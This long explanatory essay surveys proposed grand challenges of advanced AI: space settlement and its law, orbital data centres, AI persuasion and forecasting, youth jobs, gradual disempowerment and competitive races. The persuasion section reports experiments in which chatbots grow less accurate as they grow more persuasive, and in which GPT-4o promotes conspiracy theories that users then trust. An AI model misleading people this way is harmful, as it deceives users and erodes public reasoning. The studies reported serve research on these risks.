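The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so this is roughly 14 seconds of its output. It is also about 1,000 years of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or nine million years of humanity's current energy use. Settlement on this scale therefore first requires an enormous solar industry in space. A single probe would need only about eight hours of the world's energy use, so a country that wanted just the nearest few stars could start much earlier.

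The calculation leaves out the energy lost in launching, the work of building the probes and launchers, and the need to slow down on arrival. Without braking, a probe would fly through its target system within hours, but a probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel from the start. Even with an optimistic fusion engine whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a one-kilogram payload travelling at 99% of light speed would need about 300 billion kilograms of fuel to stop. At half the speed of light, it would need about 240 kilograms. Launching 10 billion of these slower probes, fuel included, would take about a minute and a half of the Sun's output. The need to brake therefore rules out the fastest probes, unless they can slow down some other way, such as by using a magnetic field to drag against the thin gas between the stars. Settlement would still be possible with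 the slower probes, though the ten nearest star systems would be about twenty years away instead of ten.

Self-replication is a harder problem. Nobody has built a machine that can land on bare rock and make a copy of itself, and a small probe would have to do this with very little equipment and no outside help. Living cells copy themselves, but they need the right chemicals around them and do not make computer chips.

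Whether the first settlers could keep a star system depends on how easy it is to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that settlers could surround their system with dust. A one-milligram grain would hit a probe travelling at 99% of light speed with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT. An attacker could slow down before reaching the dust, but this would give the defenders more warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of the question, so the claim that early settlers could hold their systems indefinitely is little more than a plausible guess.

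### What the law forbids and leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids countries to appropriate the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. The treaty also lets every country explore and use space freely, and makes governments responsible for supervising their companies there. It does not mention mining. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is weaker for a small asteroid, because a company that mined all of it would use up a body that no country is allowed to own.

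Several countries have written the fishing view into their laws. Since 2015, the United States has let its citizens own the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, also hold that extraction is not inherently appropriation. More than 50 countries have now signed, but not China or Russia. The Accords provide for "safety zones" around each operation, to prevent harmful interference. On the Moon, where only a few places have both ice and nearly constant sunlight, a safety zone could work much like ownership. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and none of the three largest space powers does.

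A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is trying to agree on principles for space resources. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports disagreements about how to share the benefits, what role private companies should play, and how to license and oversee them. The group's chairs divided COPUOS's *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* into topics on which members broadly agreed and proposals on which they did not. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes one of the proposals without broad agreement, which says that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. Whether it does was the central legal question, and it was still open in late 2025. A draft preamble from COPUOS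 also says, in brackets that mark disputed wording, that the principles would create no binding rights or obligations. According to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group agreed in 2026 to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six more meetings before the next annual session.

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, partly based on correspondence with senior international civil servants. The most likely occasion was UNISPACE IV, a proposed UN conference. COPUOS's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* lists space traffic, debris, lunar activities and space resources as possible topics, and 12 to 23 July 2027 as possible dates. But a year before those dates, it was still uncertain whether the conference would happen. COPUOS's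 *UNISPACE IV Draft Report Language as of 30 June 2025* (2025) discusses what would happen "if UNISPACE IV was agreed to" and leaves the funding unsettled, and UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists further informal consultations for June 2026. If the conference takes place, it could endorse principles on mining or start talks on a treaty, but it is unlikely to produce a treaty itself, since COPUOS works by consensus and the previous conference of this kind, in 1999, ended with a declaration.

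### Data centres in orbit

Companies are going ahead without waiting for these talks. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing the project as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star. The step would be very small, since data centres in orbit with a total power of 100 gigawatts would use about one part in four million billion of the Sun's output.

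The FCC approved the project, called Starmind, on 25 November (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*), but deferred part of the application (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*). The approved orbits are between 500 and 1,002 km up, while SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX had also asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but the FCC required it to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX only just met these deadlines, it would have to launch about 365 satellites a day between 2035 and 2038, compared with about seven Starlink internet satellites a day in 2025. Satellites usually last five to seven years, according to BCG, so maintaining a million would mean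 replacing at least 390 a day.

A licence for a million satellites is poor evidence that a million will be launched. An analyst quoted by S&P Global warns that companies apply for far more satellites than they launch. SpaceX has told investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates the cost independently of the launch companies, although MacAskill and Moorhouse also work at Forethought. A solar panel in orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, but launching it adds to the cost. The table shows the estimated cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. Each estimate includes $25.6 billion for computer hardware.

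| Location and assumptions | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, own solar and gas power | 36.8 |
| Earth, own power with full battery backup | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg, lighter equipment | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg, much lighter equipment | 30.3 |

Launches cost about $1,500 per kg in early 2026, and that price must fall fifteenfold before orbital data centres become competitive. This depends on SpaceX flying each Starship rocket about ten times, but as of early 2026 it had not yet reused the upper stage, the part that reaches orbit. Cooling makes up 2–5% of the total cost, so it is less of an obstacle than critics often assume. But nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit, so at a failure rate of 9% a year, a data centre would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years. Forethought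 doesn't expect orbital data centres to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but thinks they could house much of the new capacity built in the following decade.

Researchers disagree about whether the satellites would be better suited to training AI models or running them. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, favours training because operators can schedule it in batches. Forethought favours running finished models, because training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and links between satellites are far too slow for that. Forethought's objection seems decisive for the largest training runs, at least until someone physically connects the chips in orbit.

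These satellites raise the question of who may take up a shared resource, even though they mine nothing. The most useful orbits follow the line between day and night because sunlight there is almost continuous, and hundreds of thousands of satellites in them would leave less room for anyone else. Between them, the American Astronomical Society and the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, object to the risk of collisions, the atmospheric effects of satellites burning up, and the damage to astronomy. Smith reports that the FCC considers effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction. Other countries also have an interest in these orbits. China has already launched 12 satellites for its own computing constellation, which NSDPI describes as part of Chinese military doctrine for space.

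### Whether space can wait

There is a good case for leaving most decisions about owning and settling space until later. Large-scale mining and settlement would come after an industrial explosion had begun, when advanced AI could help to design the rules. Rules written now might suit the wrong technology or give the stars to today's governments. They might also be unenforceable by the time they mattered. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a reader called Tom guesses that growth on Earth alone could give one country a decisive advantage before anyone needed resources from space. A country that powerful could ignore any treaty. Little would be lost by waiting, since the expansion of the universe carries only a few of the 10 billion reachable galaxies out of range each year.

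The post's author replies that space could still matter if the leader could block others' access to it, or if an early start there became an advantage once growth on Earth reached its limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a clear legal ban would give other countries a reason to stop a land grab while they still could. They also argue that countries can agree on fair shares more easily before anyone knows who will lead. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* gives a practical reason for settling property disputes in advance: simply delaying activity in space may require more international agreement than anyone can get.

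It may already be late to agree on rules for resources near Earth before anyone knows who will lead. SpaceX is the only company close to having a cheap heavy rocket, and Forethought puts its competitors three to five years behind. The United States therefore has less reason to accept strict limits than it would if the race were even. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such rules would be easier to accept because they would cost today's companies little, but the leader would have the most reason to abandon them just as they started to apply.

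The prospects are better for other stars, because nobody is close to settling them and no company would lose money. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an agreement to ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. This would preserve the option of waiting, since a probe near the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch after launch. Countries would have to enforce the agreement before launch, by watching for the huge power supplies and launchers these probes need. Such monitoring would be easiest while few countries or companies had any industry in space.

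## Persuasion, trust and collective reasoning

A ban on settlement probes would work only if governments believed inspectors who reported violations. Most other decisions on these lists also depend on people being able to tell good evidence from bad. AI could make that harder by arguing so well and so persistently that people come to believe falsehoods, or by making people so wary of its arguments that they ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve human reasoning overall, because it can also check claims, forecast events and discuss a difficult question for as long as someone wants.

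This problem could come early, since a persuasive chatbot needs no robots or new factories. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky suggests that AI might cause widespread social dysfunction through persuasion before it speeds up science. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI able to disrupt public reasoning may arrive before AI able to help govern it. They also expect success or failure here to affect how well society handles other challenges, because a society that reasons well is less likely to mishandle new weapons or be manipulated into giving up power.

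### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds. A control group had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

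Bigger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power for training moved opinions only about 1.6 points further. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. The most effective instruction, to use plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

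The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The errors may just be a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

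A company with the best training methods could keep that advantage to itself, further concentrating power. But weaker groups could gain much of the same advantage cheaply. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts of each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules for the leading AI companies would therefore not be enough to prevent AI propaganda.

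### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Confidence in the theories fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months. This was unexpected because many researchers had thought that such beliefs served emotional or social needs and would hardly respond to evidence.

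The same three researchers have since repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Participants' average confidence in their theory started at about 80 out of 100 and fell by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in the other. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Most believers still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Among those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second.

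They also changed parts of the conversation to find out why it worked. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, and halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference. But when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so the first three changes may have had small effects. The result still fits well with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that information accounts for most of the persuasive effect.

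Talking with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even just after a shocking event, when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). In both cases the AI reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. It also did better than a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet.

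The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had talked to the AI about the Trump shooting were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

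The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a theory they were unsure about. For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively.

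Some findings are more encouraging. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12, but still reduced belief about as well. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. However, these safeguards depend on whoever controls the model, and a propagandist probably wouldn't use them. After people learned that the AI had misled them and heard a second AI rebut its claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled may never get such a correction.

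### From the laboratory to an election

None of these experiments measured votes. The participants were also paid to take part, while voters can close the window as soon as a chatbot brings up housing policy. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, detailed conversations that work best are also the ones people are least likely to choose. A rough estimate of the average shift in opinion across an electorate is:

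$$\text{average shift} = \text{share of voters reached} \times \text{effect per conversation} \times \text{share that lasts}$$

If a campaign persuaded one voter in fifty to have such a conversation, average opinion would immediately shift by 0.02 × 9.4, or about 0.2 points. If about 40% of the effect lasted a month, less than 0.1 points would remain. These points measure opinion about a policy, and many people can move a few points without changing their vote. An opposing campaign could also use its own chatbot to push opinion back. But in a very close election, a small shift among the right voters might still affect the result.

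The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the philosopher Dan Williams give a deeper reason to doubt that AI will transform elections. They argue that people are much less gullible than others assume, and often believe things because doing so justifies what they already want or shows loyalty to a group. On this view, propaganda mostly supplies arguments to people who were looking for them, so making more of it has little effect. The conspiracy experiments count against the stronger versions of this argument. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell substantially even among people who said many of their friends and family shared the theory. But Mercier and Williams could reply that these people had agreed to hear a rebuttal, which few committed partisans would do.

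The greatest danger may come from a company or government quietly tilting chatbots' answers, rather than from campaigns. It wouldn't need to find an audience as a campaign does, because a large and growing number of people already use chatbots to look things up. The tilted answers could also reach people who never agreed to a political discussion. The experiments don't show how well this would work, since their models argued openly for one side. Auditors could look for it by asking a chatbot matching questions about rival parties and comparing the answers.

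MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about ideas that people spread to one another. False beliefs about witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe, and AI could search for ideas that spread just as well. One result from the conspiracy experiments is mildly reassuring. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, the AI that argued against conspiracy theories had a large effect on the posts, while the AI that promoted the theories had little effect. People may be more cautious about what they say in public than about what they privately come to suspect.

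### When people stop listening

If people know that AI can argue well for anything, they may decide not to trust any of its arguments. That would protect them from some lies, but they would also lose much of the benefit of honest AI advice. This could happen even if AI propaganda never persuaded many people, because hearing that it might would be enough to make them distrustful.

Some evidence suggests that distrust already weakens good arguments. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person, but gave it the same instructions in both cases. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among participants who were told it was an AI and by about 13 among those who were told it was a person. The first group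 also considered it less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no meaningful difference between the two labels in an earlier experiment on a wider range of conspiracy theories, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful about health, or may have become more suspicious of AI since then. Two studies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Across three experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that even people with low trust in AI lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group did. But people who distrust AI completely probably never sign up to talk to one.

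A more worrying problem is that people may trust the wrong systems. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants rated an AI that promoted conspiracy theories about as unbiased as one that argued against them. They also thought the AI promoting the theories gave better arguments and more new information, and in the first experiment it raised their trust in AI more. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users will prefer honest models, so that competition will favour honesty. These results give reason to doubt this, at least where users never find out that a model misled them. Competition would work better if independent testers published how often each model makes false claims.

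### Checking claims and forecasting events

Fact-checking organisations have limited influence because few people use or trust them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches written context to misleading posts, a better model. AI could supply such context much faster, and could point out manipulative arguments as well as false claims. AI can already check claims in large numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It is less clear whether readers would accept the ratings, since people often keep a political view after learning that one of the facts behind it is wrong.

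Forecasting offers a more objective way for AI to earn trust, because events eventually show who was right. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.01.

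In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events, still outperformed the best AI models on a test called ForecastBench. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their lead at 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July, earlier than projected, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

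The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, since an earlier model's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it had seen. But copying can't fully explain every system's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than the market, yet averaging its forecasts with market prices gave better results than the prices alone, which would not have happened if it had only copied them.

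A newer contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question on the site's own scale, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Chance could easily explain the newer lead. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of the best ten. The best AI is therefore about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Since it can also answer far more of them, it could give officials forecasts on many decisions that no expert has time to study.

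### Important truths that people ignore

AI might also discover things that people do not want to hear. Evolution and the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun upset the social order, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to produce more such ideas. They think the biggest risk may be that society fails to take these ideas seriously, because institutions change slowly, some people profit from old methods, and others have learned to distrust anything an AI argues.

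Some people hope that AI with a good record in forecasting or mathematics will earn trust on harder questions. That is reasonable for questions such as whether a new policy will reduce unemployment, because people can eventually check the answer. It is much less convincing for ethical claims, such as that people owe far more to digital minds than they thought. A system could predict elections perfectly and still have learned its developer's moral views. People would have good reason to be slow to accept such a claim, and to ask whether AI systems trained separately by rival developers reached the same conclusion through arguments that humans could follow.

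## Jobs, competition and the gradual loss of human influence

People can decide how far to trust an AI adviser, but they may have less choice about competing with AI for work. In their lists of challenges, Amodei gives economic disruption its own heading, while MacAskill and Moorhouse divide the subject between concentrated power and abundance.

A separate entry for job loss makes sense if losing work is a serious harm in itself, even for people who find other work within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse might not count a decade of high unemployment as a grand challenge if societies recovered. In their approach, jobs matter mainly because they give most people an income and some bargaining power. The two problems also call for different decisions. Retraining and unemployment pay help people who have lost a job, while the ownership and taxation of capital determine who has money once few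 people earn wages. A list written for governments should probably keep the two separate.

### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

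Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap between them is:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} \approx 0.19$$

The exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with less exposed occupations. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by less than 19%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more or cutting base pay. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap for older workers.

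Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The evidence that it did includes the fact that losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is less pronounced in national surveys. It also shrinks after adjusting for education, though this is harder to interpret because AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college.

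In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report a similar pattern. Since late 2022, they find, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also find that fewer contracts are ending, and that firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. Employers have fewer jobs to fill when fewer people leave, so lower turnover could explain part of the fall in hiring.

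The evidence that AI is reducing hiring is weaker in Canada. A recent Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study for the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations since 2019, relative to less exposed ones, although that period starts well before ChatGPT's release.

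In the United States, France and Canada, the problem is getting hired rather than keeping a job. *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring. When business slows, employers often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so newcomers would suffer first even without AI. A slowdown could therefore explain much of what happened in Canada, but it does not explain why young Americans lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI while gaining them in less exposed ones.

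Swedish records covering the whole workforce also suggest that AI is reducing employment among young people. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations within the same employer. Comparing jobs within the same employer rules out the explanation that exposed workers happened to work for struggling firms. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody knows by how much, or how many of the people affected found other work.

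### Losing influence without a takeover

All of this evidence comes from a period when employers still need most of their workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if employers no longer needed them, people could permanently lose control of their societies, even if nobody staged a coup and every AI system did what its users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to operate, and the researchers think this dependence may matter more.

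Companies produce coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. About 60% of US economic output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the total. If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. People might still get richer for a while. If their income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, they would live better than before, but their share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. People might get little warning from wages, which in one simplified model rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

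Governments need people for taxes, administration and security. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would have less to fear from protests.

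Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit on harmful ideologies would weaken if AI systems wrote and passed on much of what people read. A small, mostly harmless example has already occurred. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an erratic persona called Sydney. People wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

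These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did to protect their sales. Fixing one problem might make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Competition would make it hard for anyone to limit their use of AI, because a firm whose staff reviewed every decision could lose to one that let AI decide.

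### Whether ownership, votes and laws would be enough

People could keep control as owners even if they stopped working. As long as AI systems cannot own property, every company's profits ultimately belong to people, who can spend them as they like. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners would delegate more and more decisions to AI, until markets moved too fast for anyone to follow. But owners can delegate without losing control, as someone who leaves their savings to a fund manager can still withdraw them. Ownership looks like a good safeguard, but it would do little for the many people who own almost nothing unless governments gave them a stake.

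People can still vote when they don't have a job. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, partly because they vote. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, partly because its institutions were already strong when the oil was found. These cases give good reason to doubt that a government stops responding to people as soon as it no longer needs their labour. Still, Norway needs its workers and soldiers, retired people have working relatives who care what happens to them, and no democracy has yet been tested in conditions where almost nobody's work was needed.

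Laws could reserve certain decisions for human judges and ministers, or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI might draft and interpret laws until people could no longer understand them, and that countries with strict rules would fall behind. They also point out that companies can influence the government meant to regulate them. Safeguards can therefore fail, but they don't always. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking.

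A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI, or leave AI companies with fewer customers. Defenders of the scenario could answer that if one country restricted AI, others would keep developing it, so only an international backlash could stop the process.

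The claim that AI would weaken institutions' reasons to serve people is convincing, but it is much less certain that the resulting loss of human influence would be permanent. People would start with the votes, property and legal authority, and could use them before losing them. To do so, they would need to notice the problem in time, which is difficult when the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

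### When recklessness pays

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this gradual handover as one result of competitive pressure. Another is a race to the bottom, in which countries or companies abandon safety or ethical standards to keep up with rivals. A country that skipped safety tests, ignored pollution or gave digital minds no protection might grow faster than more careful countries and so gain a larger share of the world economy. The careful countries might lower their own standards in response.

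Rapid growth makes caution more expensive. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts rules that cut its growth by a third. If it grows at 2% a year instead of 3%, its rival will be about 10% larger after ten years. If it grows at 20% instead of 30%, its rival will be 2.2 times as large:

$$\left(\frac{1.30}{1.20}\right)^{10} \approx 2.2$$

Cutting corners can also slow growth. A serious accident can shut down an industry, and governments of large markets can require foreign companies to meet their standards. The danger is greatest when the damage falls on other people or appears only after the reckless country has won, which is also a problem in military races.

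Extortion could reward recklessness more directly. Only a group that does not value its own members' lives can convincingly threaten to release a pathogen that might kill them, so cheaper biological weapons would give such a group more bargaining power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest, far more speculatively, that extortionists might one day threaten to torture simulations of a victim's family. A firm policy of never paying would discourage people who want money, but not people willing to carry out the threat anyway. Protection against pathogens would help against both by weakening the threat.

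AI could also help people escape these races by making agreements easier to reach. Many deals fail because neither side wants to reveal what it would accept. Suppose one company would sell a patent for at least $60 million and another would pay up to $80 million. If both bluff, they may never agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that AI delegates could share these limits with each other, report only the final deal and delete everything else.

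Forgetting alone would not be enough. If the delegates always split the difference, the price would be $70 million, and the seller could work out the buyer's limit from that price and its own limit. Each company would also gain by giving its delegate a false limit. The delegates would need a pricing rule that does not reveal the limits and a way to discourage the companies from lying. Governments negotiating over weapons would also need to trust whoever built the delegates.

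Better monitoring may be more useful for stopping races. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but that these countries cannot easily check whether the others are keeping their word. AI inspectors might detect forbidden work without revealing a laboratory's other secrets. If countries could check one another's safety standards in the same way, a careful country would have less reason to fear that its rivals were cheating. The same tools could help companies fix prices, so easier cooperation would not always benefit the public.

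### Abundance and who receives it

MacAskill and Moorhouse give abundance its own entry because a society could avoid every disaster and still miss most of the benefits. They estimate that technological progress raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the last century. A hundred years of that progress multiplies income by:

$$1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$$

The paper calls a 2.7-fold rise in incomes 270% growth, but it is 170% growth. Incomes might not rise this much within a decade, because new technology takes time to spread. An industrial explosion could add far more, perhaps thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wanted them.

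Gains this large could give rivals a reason to cooperate. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning a struggle for the whole world economy, which would then be ten times its present size. On average, the country can expect five times today's world output. If cooperation made the economy a hundred times its present size, a 20% share would be 20 times today's output, or four times what the country could expect from the struggle. But governments also compete because they fear stronger neighbours, and a country with 20% of a huge economy might still worry about one with 60%.

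Richer countries have tended to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become democratic more often. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore hope that early wealth from AI would make societies more careful. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about oil states is a reason for caution, because most rich democracies grew rich through their citizens' work, and wealth that did not depend on that work might have a different political effect.

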